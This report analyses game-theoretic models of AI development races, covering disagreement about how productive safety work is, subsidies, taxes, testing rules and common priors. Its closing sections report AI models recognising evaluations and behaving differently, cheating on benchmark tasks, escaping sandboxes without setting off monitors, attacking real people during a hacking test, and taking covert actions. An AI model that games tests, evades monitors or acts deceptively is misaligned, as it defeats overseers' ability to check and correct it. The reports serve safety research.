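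Even a small lead can matter when both developers are close to the turning point. In this equilibrium, a developer's chance of winning is proportional to its perceived safety, σ, so its safety effort is proportional to σ²(1−σ), which peaks at a perceived safety of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Suppose the true A is 0.7, but one developer believes it is 0.8 and the other 0.65. They estimate their risks at 35% and 40% respectively, which add up to less than 100%. The overestimator still does slightly more safety work, 2.36 units against 2.30, because it is also slightly more likely to win.

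**A safety-performance trade-off.** When θ is positive, the overestimator's extra speed makes its own system harder to secure, so it needs more safety effort than its rival to be equally safe. At θ = 1, with α = β = 1 and d = 0, the overestimator can never be the safer developer in equilibrium. As before, it could be safer only if the two developers' perceived chances of disaster added up to more than one. But in this version, a developer puts effort into speed only if its perceived safety exceeds its chance of winning. Since the chances of winning add up to one, the perceived safeties must add up to more than one, so the perceived chances of disaster must add up to less than one.

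When developers have equal chances of winning, a positive disaster cost d doesn't change the rule but makes the hard case less common. Developers with more to lose do more safety work, so they expect less danger. In the hard case above, beliefs of 1 and 0.5 give perceived risks of 50% and 71%. If q and r stay the same and 1 + d doubles, these risks fall to 35% and 50%. Their sum drops below one, and the developer with the lower belief now does more safety work, 2.00 units against 1.83.

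The disaster cost, d, also changes who is more likely to win. At d = 0, the overestimator wins slightly more than half the time. At d = 1, its well-informed rival speeds up to keep the less safe system from winning, and the overestimator wins 49% of the time. An underestimator has the same motive to stop its rival, and wins 52% of the time.

Under independent risk, it also matters that an overestimator overrates its rival's precautions. For small disagreements and equal chances of winning, this moves the turning point from a perceived risk of one half to one third, so the overestimator is safer over a wider range of beliefs. In the table, developer 2's pessimism lowers the total risk by about 15% of its original level, compared with 20% under winner-only risk.

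### Whether a pessimist would stay in the race

In the hard case, a developer that expects to cause a disaster if it wins may prefer not to race at all. The formulas for speed and safety effort give its best choices if it does race. They don't show whether racing is worthwhile, which requires a separate check.

With α = β = 1, θ = 0 and d = 0, a developer that stays in spends q·σ(1−σ) on safety and q(1−q)·σ on speed. Subtracting both from its expected prize, q·σ, leaves

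u = q · σ · (σ + q − 1)

A developer that puts in no effort gets zero. Staying in is therefore worthwhile only if

1 − σ ≤ q

so its perceived chance of disaster must not exceed its chance of winning. For two developers, the chances of winning add up to one, so the perceived chances of disaster can't add up to more than one if both stay in. With these parameters, the sum-to-one rule can therefore never favour the overestimator in an equilibrium with equal chances of winning.

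The hard case in the table fails this test. With d = 0 and equal chances of winning, K = 4 corresponds to a price of r = 1/8. A developer that believes A is 1 expects to break even. One that believes A is 0.5 expects to lose 0.030, and one that believes A is 0.3 expects to lose 0.018, so both would rather leave.

Leaving doesn't produce a stable outcome either. The remaining developer would win however slowly it went, so it would cut its speed effort to almost nothing. The pessimist could then return and win with little effort, which would give its rival a reason to speed up again. Jensen and colleagues find equilibria by letting each developer respond repeatedly to the other's last choice, and they say in their appendix that this method isn't guaranteed to converge. They also warn that their model probably describes such situations poorly, because it has no real way for developers to enter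 or leave.

There is still a narrow range in which the overestimator is safer and both developers stay. Two developers with nearly equal beliefs fall in this range if they put the risk between 1/3 and 1/2. At r = 0.05, their beliefs would be between about 0.4 and 0.9, far below the true A of 10 in the main example. The earlier pair, with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.65, both stay because their perceived risks of 35% and 40% are below their chances of winning, 52% and 48%.

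The condition 1 − σ ≤ q applies to any number of developers, but it is harder to meet when there are more rivals. Five equal developers would all stay in the race only if each estimated its own risk at 20% or less.

The result depends strongly on how quickly returns diminish. For other values of α and β, the condition becomes

α(1−σ) + β(1−q) ≤ 1

This always holds at α = β = 0.5. A developer can then get some safety and some chance of winning by spending a little, so it scales back instead of leaving the race. Hard cases can therefore be equilibria when returns diminish quickly.

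A trade-off between safety and performance also keeps pessimists in the race. A developer that takes part can go slowly enough to make its system easier to secure, and at α = β = 1, θ = 1 and d = 0, its expected payoff is q²·σ, which is always positive. But as shown above, the overestimator is never the safer developer in that version of the model.

### Leaving when a disaster hurts everyone

When d is positive, a developer that leaves the race can still suffer from its rival's disaster, so it may stay even if it expects a negative payoff. For example, if two developers correctly believe that A is 1.25, with α = β = 1, θ = 0, d = 1 and r = 0.05, each puts the risk at 20% and expects a payoff of −0.16. A developer that left while its rival kept its efforts the same would expect −0.20, so both stay.

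Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, contrasts this kind of trap with a nuclear standoff. There, a country that doesn't strike first keeps the peace, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back. In Tan's AI race, waiting gives no such protection, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision of a player that trusts both systems equally.

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, the cancellation is only partial, because a higher d makes a developer spend more on safety if it stays in the race. It doesn't make winning more attractive compared with losing to an equally safe rival. With α = β = 1 and θ = 0, two level developers with the same belief stay only if they put the risk at or below 1/(2(1+d)), which is 50% at d = 0 and 25% at d = 1. Even at α = β = 0.5, level developers leave before the perceived risk reaches 50% if the loss from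 a disaster is more than twice the prize. High stakes can therefore keep a developer in an unprofitable race while making the hard case less likely.

Under independent risk, leaving the race removes one source of danger. Even ignoring the cost of its efforts, a developer has reason to stay only if its perceived safety odds exceed d/q. At d = 1 and q = 1/2, it must believe its own risk of causing a disaster is below one third. The published formula can't represent this choice properly because, at θ = 0, it treats a developer that does no safety work as certain to cause a disaster, even if that developer does nothing at all.

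Developers may also have options between racing and quitting, such as pausing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that pauses keeps earning profits from the capability it already has and can resume at any time. Its rival still has its own reason to avoid disaster. When risk is high enough, no equilibrium has both firms racing forever. Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon with a similar result. Its players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. A shared fear of disaster may therefore lead to a joint slowdown, which the one-shot model can't represent.

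If a developer did leave, total risk could fall considerably. In Gan's baseline, going from three racing labs to two lowers the research share from 50% to 11% and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, because each lab has fewer rivals to take the prize from. But Gan's labs all have the same beliefs. If developers disagreed, the pessimist would be the most likely to leave, so the overestimator would remain.

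In contests without a disaster, overconfident players can drive out accurate ones. In the simplest version of Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's many-player contest, this happens when the overconfident players together spend more than the prize is worth. Five players who exaggerate their impact fourfold spend 1.25 times the prize, so an accurate sixth player stays out. If they exaggerate it sixteenfold, they become complacent and spend only 0.8 times the prize, so the accurate player joins. Accurate players stay out because the competition is too fierce, whereas the pessimistic developer leaves because it expects the prize to be worthless.

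### Three ways to compare the developers

Even when both developers stay, the question of who is safer has three possible meanings.

- A developer's own safety is the chance that its system is safe if it wins.
- Its share of the risk also counts how often it wins. Under winner-only risk, it contributes q_i(1−σ_i) to the chance of disaster, with σ_i calculated using the true A.
- Total risk is the overall chance of disaster. To judge a mistake by it, one has to compare the race with one in which the developer had the correct belief.

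In the main example, the overestimator does badly on all three measures. If developer 2 believes A is 40, its system is 82.8% safe and its rival's is 89.9% safe. It contributes 8.8 of the 13.8 percentage points of total risk, or 64%, and total risk is 3.8 points higher than if it had known the true value of A. An underestimator that believes A is 2.5 does better on all three. Its system is 93.9% safe, it contributes 36% of the risk, and total risk falls by 2 points.

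The measures can conflict in a hard case. Suppose α = β = 0.5, θ = 0, d = 0 and r = 0.05, and the true A is 0.4, but one developer believes it is 0.6 and the other believes it is 0.3. Both developers stay in the race, and their perceived risks of 58% and 81% add up to well over 100%.

| | Overestimator (belief 0.6) | Underestimator (belief 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed effort | 1.01 | 0.46 |
| Safety effort | 1.45 | 0.62 |
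| Chance of winning | 60% | 40% |
| Actual safety if it wins | 32.5% | 24.0% |
| Contribution to the chance of disaster | 40.3 points | 30.6 points |

The overestimator has the safer system, but it causes more of the risk because it wins more often. The total risk is 70.9%, compared with 71.2% if both had known the truth, so the two mistakes almost cancel out. The total would be 70.3% if only the overestimator were wrong and 72.0% if only the underestimator were wrong.

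The gains from overestimating are therefore small in this example, even though the belief is 50% too high. The developer does more safety work, but safety work achieves little in this race.

Under independent risk, a developer's chance of winning doesn't affect how much danger it causes. Its own safety determines its share of the risk, so ranking the developers by safety or by share of the risk always gives the same order. Total risk can still move differently, because a mistaken developer also changes what its rival does. In the main example, a rival that overestimates A lowers the well-informed developer's safety from 89.4% to 88.4%.

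## Whom to subsidise, tax or test when developers disagree

A government or compute supplier may be able to help one developer. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, helping the more cautious one is reliably the better choice only if its rival greatly overestimates the productivity of safety work and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the disagreement is smaller, helping the developer that overestimates it can be safer, and sometimes helping either developer raises the risk. A regulator may also not know what the developers believe, and the developers may have reasons to hide it.

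### Half-price compute for one developer

Jensen and colleagues compare two developers that differ only in their beliefs about A. Developer 1 correctly believes that A is 10, and developer 2 believes that it is a higher number, A′. An outside party can offer either developer compute at half the price its rival pays. Jensen and colleagues calculate the actual overall safety under each offer for a range of values of A′ and θ, the safety-performance trade-off.

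According to their Claim 4, under winner-only risk, helping the developer with the lower belief is safer if the gap between the beliefs is large enough, whatever the other parameters are. If the gap is smaller, helping the overestimator may be safer. Under independent risk, even a large gap doesn't guarantee that helping the developer with the lower belief is safer. The claim compares the two offers only with each other, not with giving no discount.

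A discount applies to all compute, so the developer that gets it buys more speed as well as more safety. The table below shows both effects for α = 1, β = 0.5, θ = 0, d = 0 and a normal price of 0.05. The numbers come from solving the model's equations under winner-only risk and don't appear in the paper.

| Developer 2's belief A′ | Chance of disaster, no discount | Discount for developer 1 | Discount for developer 2 |
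|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 10.0% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 20 | 11.6% | 9.8% | 9.7% |
| 40 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 11.5% |
| 200 | 20.9% | 17.8% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 30.5% | 25.9% | 28.1% |

At A′ = 40, helping developer 2, the overestimator, is slightly safer than helping developer 1 because developer 2's system has more danger to remove. Without a discount, developer 2's system has a 17.3% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and developer 1's has a 10.1% chance. Half-price compute would cut developer 2's figure by 5.5 percentage points and developer 1's by 3.5. Whichever developer got the discount would win about 59% of the time. Helping developer 2 therefore makes the less safe developer more likely to win, but the larger safety gain slightly outweighs that harm.

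At A′ = 1,000, developer 2 thinks safety takes almost no effort. Even with the discount, its system has a 39% chance of causing a disaster, so it is better to make developer 1 the likelier winner. As A′ grows further, developer 2's safety effort falls towards zero, until the race ends safely only if developer 1 wins. A large enough gap therefore favours the cautious developer, and in this example the switch happens between A′ = 100 and A′ = 200, where developer 2 overestimates A more than tenfold. For the smaller errors in the table, the choice of developer changes the risk by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, while either discount lowers it by about 2.

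Under independent risk, developer 2 can cause a disaster even if it loses the race. With the same parameters and A′ = 1,000, the chance of disaster is 56.0% without a discount. Giving the discount to developer 1 lowers it only to 55.0%, but giving it to developer 2 lowers it to 47.8%, because the discount then improves the weakest precautions in the race.

### When any discount adds risk

In these examples, cheaper compute always makes the race safer. Jensen and colleagues find that it makes the race less safe for identical developers when θ is greater than α/β, because performance then increases faster than safety work can keep up.

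In an example with α = β = 0.5, θ = 2, d = 0, a normal price of 0.02 and winner-only risk, the chance of disaster is 14.8% if both developers know that A is 10. Halving the price raises that chance to 15.4% if one developer gets the discount and to 16.4% if both do. If developer 2 instead believes that A is 20, the chance is 17.9% with no discount, 18.4% with a discount for developer 1 and 19.0% with a discount for developer 2. Helping developer 1, the more cautious one, is therefore safer than helping developer 2, but helping neither is safer still. Jensen and colleagues likewise warn that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes the race less safe.

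### Developers that fear a disaster differently

A developer can also be cautious because it has a higher disaster cost, d. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the less worried developer is then often safer. In one of their examples under independent risk, one developer's d is twice the other's, and helping the less worried one is safer at every θ they plot. With the same parameters under winner-only risk, this holds only for moderately high θ. If they instead keep independent risk but make safety work ten times as productive and speed work half as productive, helping the more worried developer becomes safer when θ is high.

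They explain the result by how each developer reacts to competition. If the worried developer gets the discount, its rival cuts back on safety to keep up, and the worried developer may not be able to make up for that. If the less worried developer gets the discount, it has less pressure to hurry and can spend more on safety. The worried developer, now at a disadvantage, gives up less safety to compete.

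The blog post *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* reaches a similar conclusion about taxes under independent risk. If one developer must pay a higher price, charging the more worried one is usually safer. In the post's examples, this holds even if that developer is also better at safety work. The main exceptions are when the worried developer is worse at safety work and θ is low, or when it is better at speed and θ is in a middle range. The post tentatively links the general pattern to the fact that any developer can cause a disaster and none of them ever gives up.

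The effort formula suggests why a very large gap in beliefs matters more than indifference to disaster. With α = 1, θ = 0 and high perceived safety, a developer's safety effort is roughly

√(q · (1+d) / (r · A_i))

A developer with d = 0 still loses the prize in a disaster, so 1 + d can't fall below 1. But A_i has no upper limit, so a false belief can push safety effort arbitrarily close to zero. An uncaring developer with a correct belief still has a reason to make its own system safe, and a discount helps it do so.

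### A discount large enough to end the race

Jensen and colleagues also find that, when d is above zero, a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as desired. The other developers become practically unable to compete, so the subsidised developer can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap compute for safety. But a small subsidy may have the opposite effect because, unless θ is low, safety first falls as one developer's price drops and rises only when the price gets very low.

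Subsidising compute for safety work is effective even when a developer overestimates A, but the subsidy must be much larger. Take α = 1, θ = 0, d = 1 and a true A of 10, and suppose that the subsidised developer is almost certain to win. If it knows the true A, it makes its system 99% safe at a compute price of 0.002. If it believes that A is 1,000, the price must fall to about 0.00002 for it to reach the same safety. It would then believe that its system was 99.99% safe, so it would do that much safety work only if compute were nearly free.

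The result depends on the prize being fixed. Jensen and colleagues note that it is not strictly true if developers value performance for its own sake, for example because they want advanced AI sooner.

A lead may also be temporary. In the pacing strategy of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. A subsidy that creates a lead would therefore give safety research more time, but only until the rival closes the gap.

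### What the numerical method can establish

Jensen and colleagues support these claims with numerical calculations, not algebraic proofs. Their program starts with a guess at every developer's efforts and repeatedly updates them to the developers' best responses to each other. When the efforts stop changing, they form an equilibrium, up to a small numerical error.

They test a claim by solving the model for a finite set of parameter values, and accept the claim if it holds for all of them. They concentrate on the values that seem most likely in practice. They describe the claims as "robust observations about the model's behavior" rather than strict mathematical results.

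The warnings about moderate subsidies have firmer support than the general rule for large disagreements. One solved example is enough to show that a discount for the cautious developer can raise the risk, but no finite number of examples can prove that a rule always holds. None of these calculations tests whether the equations describe real developers.

Claim 4 also needs a condition on which developer is wrong. Jensen and colleagues state the claim for any large enough gap, but in the comparison they plot, the cautious developer knows the true A. If the gap exists because the cautious developer is far too pessimistic, the result can reverse.

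Suppose that the true A is 10, and that one developer knows this while the other, the pessimist, believes it is 0.1. With winner-only risk, α = β = 0.5, θ = 0, d = 0 and a normal price of 0.05, the chance of disaster is 13.8%. A half-price offer lowers it to 12.5% if it goes to the pessimist, but to 10.7% if it goes to the well-informed developer. The pessimist has largely given up on both safety and speed, and the well-informed developer wins about 91% of the time without a discount, so making its system safer does more good. The well-informed developer is still the better choice when the disagreement is wider. If the pessimist believes A is 0.01, the chance of disaster is 10.1% when the pessimist gets the offer and 7.8% when the well-informed developer does.

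### A regulator that cannot see beliefs

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a regulator that, unlike the outside party discussed so far, doesn't know what the developer believes. The model has one developer and two periods. In the first, the developer can release its product to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. The test may reveal how harmful the product is, and the developer then decides whether to release it in the second period. The developer may be more optimistic about the product than the regulator, and part of the harm falls on people who don't use it.

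Economists often recommend a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm that a product does to others. If the developer pays the tax after the harm happens, the tax works as long as the developer and the regulator have the same beliefs. A developer who is more optimistic than the regulator expects to pay less than the regulator thinks it will owe. For example, suppose each sale is worth 50, the regulator expects it to do 80 of harm, and the developer expects 30. The developer sells the product because it expects a profit of 20 after tax, although the regulator expects a net loss of 30.

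The regulator could instead charge the developer for the harm it expects. In this example, a charge of 80 would stop the sale whatever the developer believed. But the charge also has to produce the right amount of testing, which is harder. An optimistic developer thinks a test will probably show that the product is worth releasing, so it values testing too highly and exposes too many people. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers, a developer whose estimate of the ratio of benefits to costs is twice the regulator's will want four times as many testers, up to the number that guarantees an answer.

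The correct tax would cancel out this excess, so it would have to depend on the developer's belief. More optimistic developers would pay more, which would give every developer a reason to feign pessimism. A single tax rate avoids this problem, but it can only balance developers' errors on average, so some would still test on too many people and others on too few.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose requiring a test when the regulator expects a full release to do more harm than good. The regulator limits the first release to a test of a fixed size, then uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or order the developer to withdraw the product. In their model, developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator, so they all want to test on at least as many people as the limit allows. They therefore all choose the limit, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them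 believes.

This result depends on the regulator's beliefs, which Guerreiro and colleagues use to judge what is best for society. If those beliefs are wrong, the policy will be wrong too. The limit also can't make an unusually pessimistic developer test more. Their proof that taxes fail covers only taxes that charge the same amount for every sale. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the approved number of users would work as well as the limit, but it would amount to the same rule.

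Fines have a similar problem in the race model. Suppose α = 1, θ = 0, d = 0, the price is 0.05, the true A is 10 and the chance of winning is fixed at one half. A developer that believes A is 40 would make its system as safe as a well-informed developer's if the fine for causing a disaster were about 2.4 times the prize. If it believed A was 1,000, the fine would have to be about 80 times the prize. The regulator would need to know the developer's belief to set the fine, and the developer might be unable to pay it. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when a developer's payments can't exceed its revenue, taxes on actual harm fail even if everyone agrees about the risk, while required testing still works.

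However, their model has no race, and rivals could change how testing works. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early. But a firm may also delay to learn from its rivals' experiments without taking part in them. Public test results could encourage such delays.

Checking safety also doesn't necessarily slow development. Gan applies a model of racing labs to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord includes internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before the accord, so the audits can reduce risk only by improving safety work. A release decision could do more, because it can keep an unsafe product off the market,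 but it comes too late to prevent an accident during development.

### Backing the most safety-conscious developer

The argument for backing the most safety-conscious developer is that a large enough lead would let it be careful and might make its rivals give up. The model supports this if the developer's beliefs are roughly right, its rival greatly overestimates how productive safety work is, and the danger comes from the winner. It also supports a subsidy so large that the rivals can't compete. It gives much less support to a moderate subsidy in a close race, because a rival that stays in may do less safety work. And if the developer is cautious because it has more to lose, helping the less worried rival may be safer.

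Selecting a developer by its stated beliefs would also give developers a reason to misstate them. At A′ = 40 in the discount table, developer 2 expects a payoff of 0.44 if it gets the discount and 0.26 if its rival does, so it could gain a lot by claiming to believe that safety work is unproductive. Jensen and colleagues leave the effects of concealing beliefs to future work. They also suggest studying contracts in which a developer gets cheaper compute in return for committing to a set level of safety. A developer's private belief would then matter less, provided someone could check whether it kept the commitment.

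Another option is to subsidise safety work by any developer. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* proposes tax credits for safety research and government purchasing that favours systems verified as safe. In the same example at A′ = 40, halving the price of safety effort alone for both developers lowers the chance of disaster from 13.7% to 9.9%. Halving the price of all compute for the cautious developer lowers it only to 11.7% and costs about three times as much. Whoever runs the cheaper policy doesn't need to know the developers' beliefs, but does need to tell safety work from speed work, and Jensen and colleagues point out that the same compute can serve both.

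Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of advanced AI. It also makes that AI safer when there are few firms, but more dangerous when the number of firms exceeds a critical level. UChicago Harris (2026), reporting on that work, describes a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed and could encourage private firms to be more careful too. Such a project would differ from the cautious developers in Jensen and colleagues' model, who care about safety only because a disaster would make them lose the prize or suffer other losses. Jensen and colleagues say their warning about subsidies wouldn't apply to a developer that cared purely about safety.

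Even a developer that is certain to be careful can remove only part of the risk by acting alone. If one of the three labs in Gan's baseline cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the level best for all three together, the others cut theirs only to 35% and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three had to make the same cut, the risk would fall to 6%, so the single lab achieves about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

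## Where the disagreement comes from and whether it lasts

The comparisons so far assume that each developer knows what its rival believes about A, the productivity of safety work, and keeps its own belief anyway. Such a disagreement could last for years, because the evidence that would settle it is scarce and developers can interpret much of it in two ways. It is harder to tell whether leading developers disagree like this, since their public statements and spending show only roughly what they believe.

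### Aumann's theorem

The theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) rules out disagreement only between people who share a prior and whose probabilities are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin. Two people start out thinking every possible bias of the coin is equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each had tossed the coin several times, and neither knew how many tosses the other had made, one exchange might not be enough. But the theorem implies that they would end up agreeing if they kept exchanging their revised numbers.

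If two AI developers had a common prior and differed only because they had run different experiments, an optimist that learned of its rival's doubts would treat them as evidence and lower its own estimate of how productive safety work is. This updating would eliminate the open disagreement that Jensen and colleagues assume.

Two people can know each other's beliefs and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples shows. There are four equally likely states, and an event happens in states 1 and 4. The first person can tell only whether the state is in the first two or the last two. The second can tell only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, the first person puts the chance of the event at 1/2 and the second puts it at 1/3. Each knows the other's number. But the second person can't rule out state 3, where the first person wouldn't know the second's number. The numbers are therefore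 not common knowledge, and the two people can go on disagreeing.

A lasting disagreement between two developers doesn't prove that their priors differ. Aumann notes that people who tell each other their probabilities make them common knowledge only if they trust each other, and competing developers have reasons to misstate their views. A developer that shared a prior with its rival would change its mind once it was sure that the rival was sincere. The equilibria of Jensen and colleagues' model describe the race only if the developers' priors differ, so that each would keep its view even if it were sure that the other was sincere.

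People may also disagree because they think others reason badly. Aumann mentions systematic biases and the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard unpleasant information. A developer that has staked its business on advanced AI might disregard evidence that safety work achieves little, because it finds that evidence unpleasant. A rival that suspected this would have reason to discount the developer's optimism, even if the two started with the same prior.

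### Whether rational developers can have different priors

The common-prior condition goes back to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept this when they readily accept that utilities are personal. Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each decision-maker. By this reasoning, a developer that starts with little faith in safety work is no more irrational than one that dislikes risk.

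One worry about dropping the common-prior condition is that a theorist who can choose everybody's prior can explain anything. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, inspired by Morris, aims to show otherwise. In Jensen and colleagues' model, for example, once the modeller has fixed the beliefs, the equations determine who is faster and who is safer, and those predictions could turn out to be wrong.

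A more serious objection concerns where priors come from. Suppose a developer believes in safety work mainly because its founders trained in one research group, and would have been sceptical if they had trained in another. Once it realises this, it has some reason to trust its prior less. The objection is weaker if the developer can explain why its founders' training was a better guide to the question than the other group's would have been.

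With most technologies, people who start with different views move closer to agreement as they see a long record of successes and failures. Nobody has such a record for AI systems far more capable than their makers. Developers have to extrapolate from weaker systems, and they can reasonably differ about how far to do so.

### What words and spending reveal

Developers have published more about how hard safety is to measure than about how much safety a unit of effort produces. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, says that the company can't claim progress on alignment (making models behave as intended) without being able to measure it, and that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a similar doubt in Anthropic's 2026 Risk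 Report, which warns that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. That would weaken the tests as evidence. A developer could make either company's statement whether its A_i was high or low.

Anthropic addressed the difficulty of the problem more directly in a 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company described scenarios ranging from one in which existing methods are largely sufficient to one in which the problem is essentially unsolvable, and said it didn't know which was true. Jensen and colleagues' model simplifies this uncertainty by giving each developer a single value for A.

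Experts outside the companies also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Of all respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But the survey did not measure beliefs about A, and people who are equally concerned about a risk can disagree about how much safety work reduces it.

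Companies also have commercial reasons to look careful. OpenAI says it will keep investing "substantial resources" in measuring alignment, but gives no amount. Customers and regulators will also read that statement, and it does not show what the company actually spends. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. In late 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei had described steps Anthropic had taken on its own towards what he wants AI legislation to require. How much these steps reveal depends on what, if anything, Anthropic gave up to take them.

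Test results are further evidence, and they differ widely between companies. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covers a benchmark by the security startup Gray Swan that measures how often AI agents cheat instead of doing a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. A low rate could come from greater effort, better methods or a model that is better at recognizing the test, so we can't infer from these results what any of the companies believes.

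Even exact figures for safety spending would not be enough to determine the belief, because safety effort first rises and then falls as the belief increases. In the earlier example with K = 4, α = 1 and θ = 0, a safety effort of 0.75 fits both a belief of 4, which implies a perceived risk of 25%, and a belief of 0.44, which implies a perceived risk of 75%.

An observer who could see speed effort as well could tell these two developers apart. With two developers, winner-only risk, θ = 0 and d = 0, dividing the effort formula by the speed formula gives

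1 − σ_i = (β/α) · (1 − q_i) · X_s / X_p

The left side is the developer's perceived chance of disaster if it wins. For example, if α = β and the race is even, a developer that puts one unit into safety for every ten it puts into speed thinks this chance is 5%. The rival could then infer A_i from the efforts.

To make this inference from spending figures, an observer would also need to know d and which compute counts as safety effort. If the developer would also lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth (d = 1), and the rival seems equally safe, the same split of resources implies a perceived risk of only 2.5%. An observer who didn't know d could therefore mistake a developer with a lot to lose for one that doubts safety work.

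### How little a safe record proves

The most direct evidence about A would be the number of disasters that happen at a given level of safety effort. But disasters are rare, and a large one might end the race.

Suppose two developers' beliefs about A differ by a factor of ten, and they watch a series of equally risky releases. Each safe release multiplies the odds in favour of the higher belief by σ_H/σ_L, the ratio of the chances of safety that the two beliefs imply. If the doubter puts the risk at 10% per release, the optimist puts it at 1.1%, and it takes 32 safe releases in a row to shift the odds by a factor of 20. If the doubter puts the risk at 1%, it takes 332, and at 0.1%, more than 3,300. A single disaster would shift the odds about tenfold in the other direction.

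Each safe release is very weak evidence for the optimist's view, so until a disaster happens, the record may count slightly against a doubter, even one that is right.

Real releases also differ in risk. Each generation of models is more capable than the last, so a good record with old models is only indirect evidence about new ones. OpenAI also notes that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use, or may occur only under conditions that existing tests don't cover.

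Developers can learn much faster about failures that are common and easy to produce. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes tests of "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time the institute's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Two developers that disagreed about the value of this work could settle much of their dispute by repeating the test. They could still disagree about whether progress against jailbreaks also helps prevent a disaster.

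### Tests that models recognise

Controlled tests could make up for the shortage of real failures, but many models now suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models before release. In 96% of the episodes of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This figure doesn't show how often the model behaved differently as a result.

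Two other results concern whether test awareness changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports Anthropic's finding that test awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little information about the size or direction of the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a task that tempts a model to cheat. When a sentence in the prompt told Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark, its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

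A test can be much weaker evidence of safety if unsafe models suspect that they are being tested. Suppose that a safe model always passes, while an unsafe model fails 80% of the time if it doesn't suspect a test and always passes if it does. If unsafe models never suspect a test, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 5. If they suspect a test half of the time, the factor is 1.7. If they suspect a test 96% of the time, it is 1.03, so a pass is almost no evidence of safety.

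In this example, a failure still proves that the model is unsafe. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that the setting may be simulated. It examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test of its hacking skills. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

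But suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared six models' respect for warnings in a test and in similar real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. Their success depended on what they thought the test was measuring. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The match between test cases and real cases was approximate, and six models are a small sample. Still, developers can't correct for test awareness just by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

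Watching models in real use avoids some of these problems, but monitors miss things too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the least protected of its simulated sandboxes, as 凤凰网 reports, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 actually attempted succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. (The model refused to try in 64% of all episodes, and the monitor saw only its actions, not its reasoning.)

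### The same evidence, two conclusions

These problems affect estimates of A directly. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* covers a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a training method meant to stop models from acting deceptively. The method reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13.0% to 0.4%. But it also made the model mention more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that such thoughts themselves reduced covert actions.

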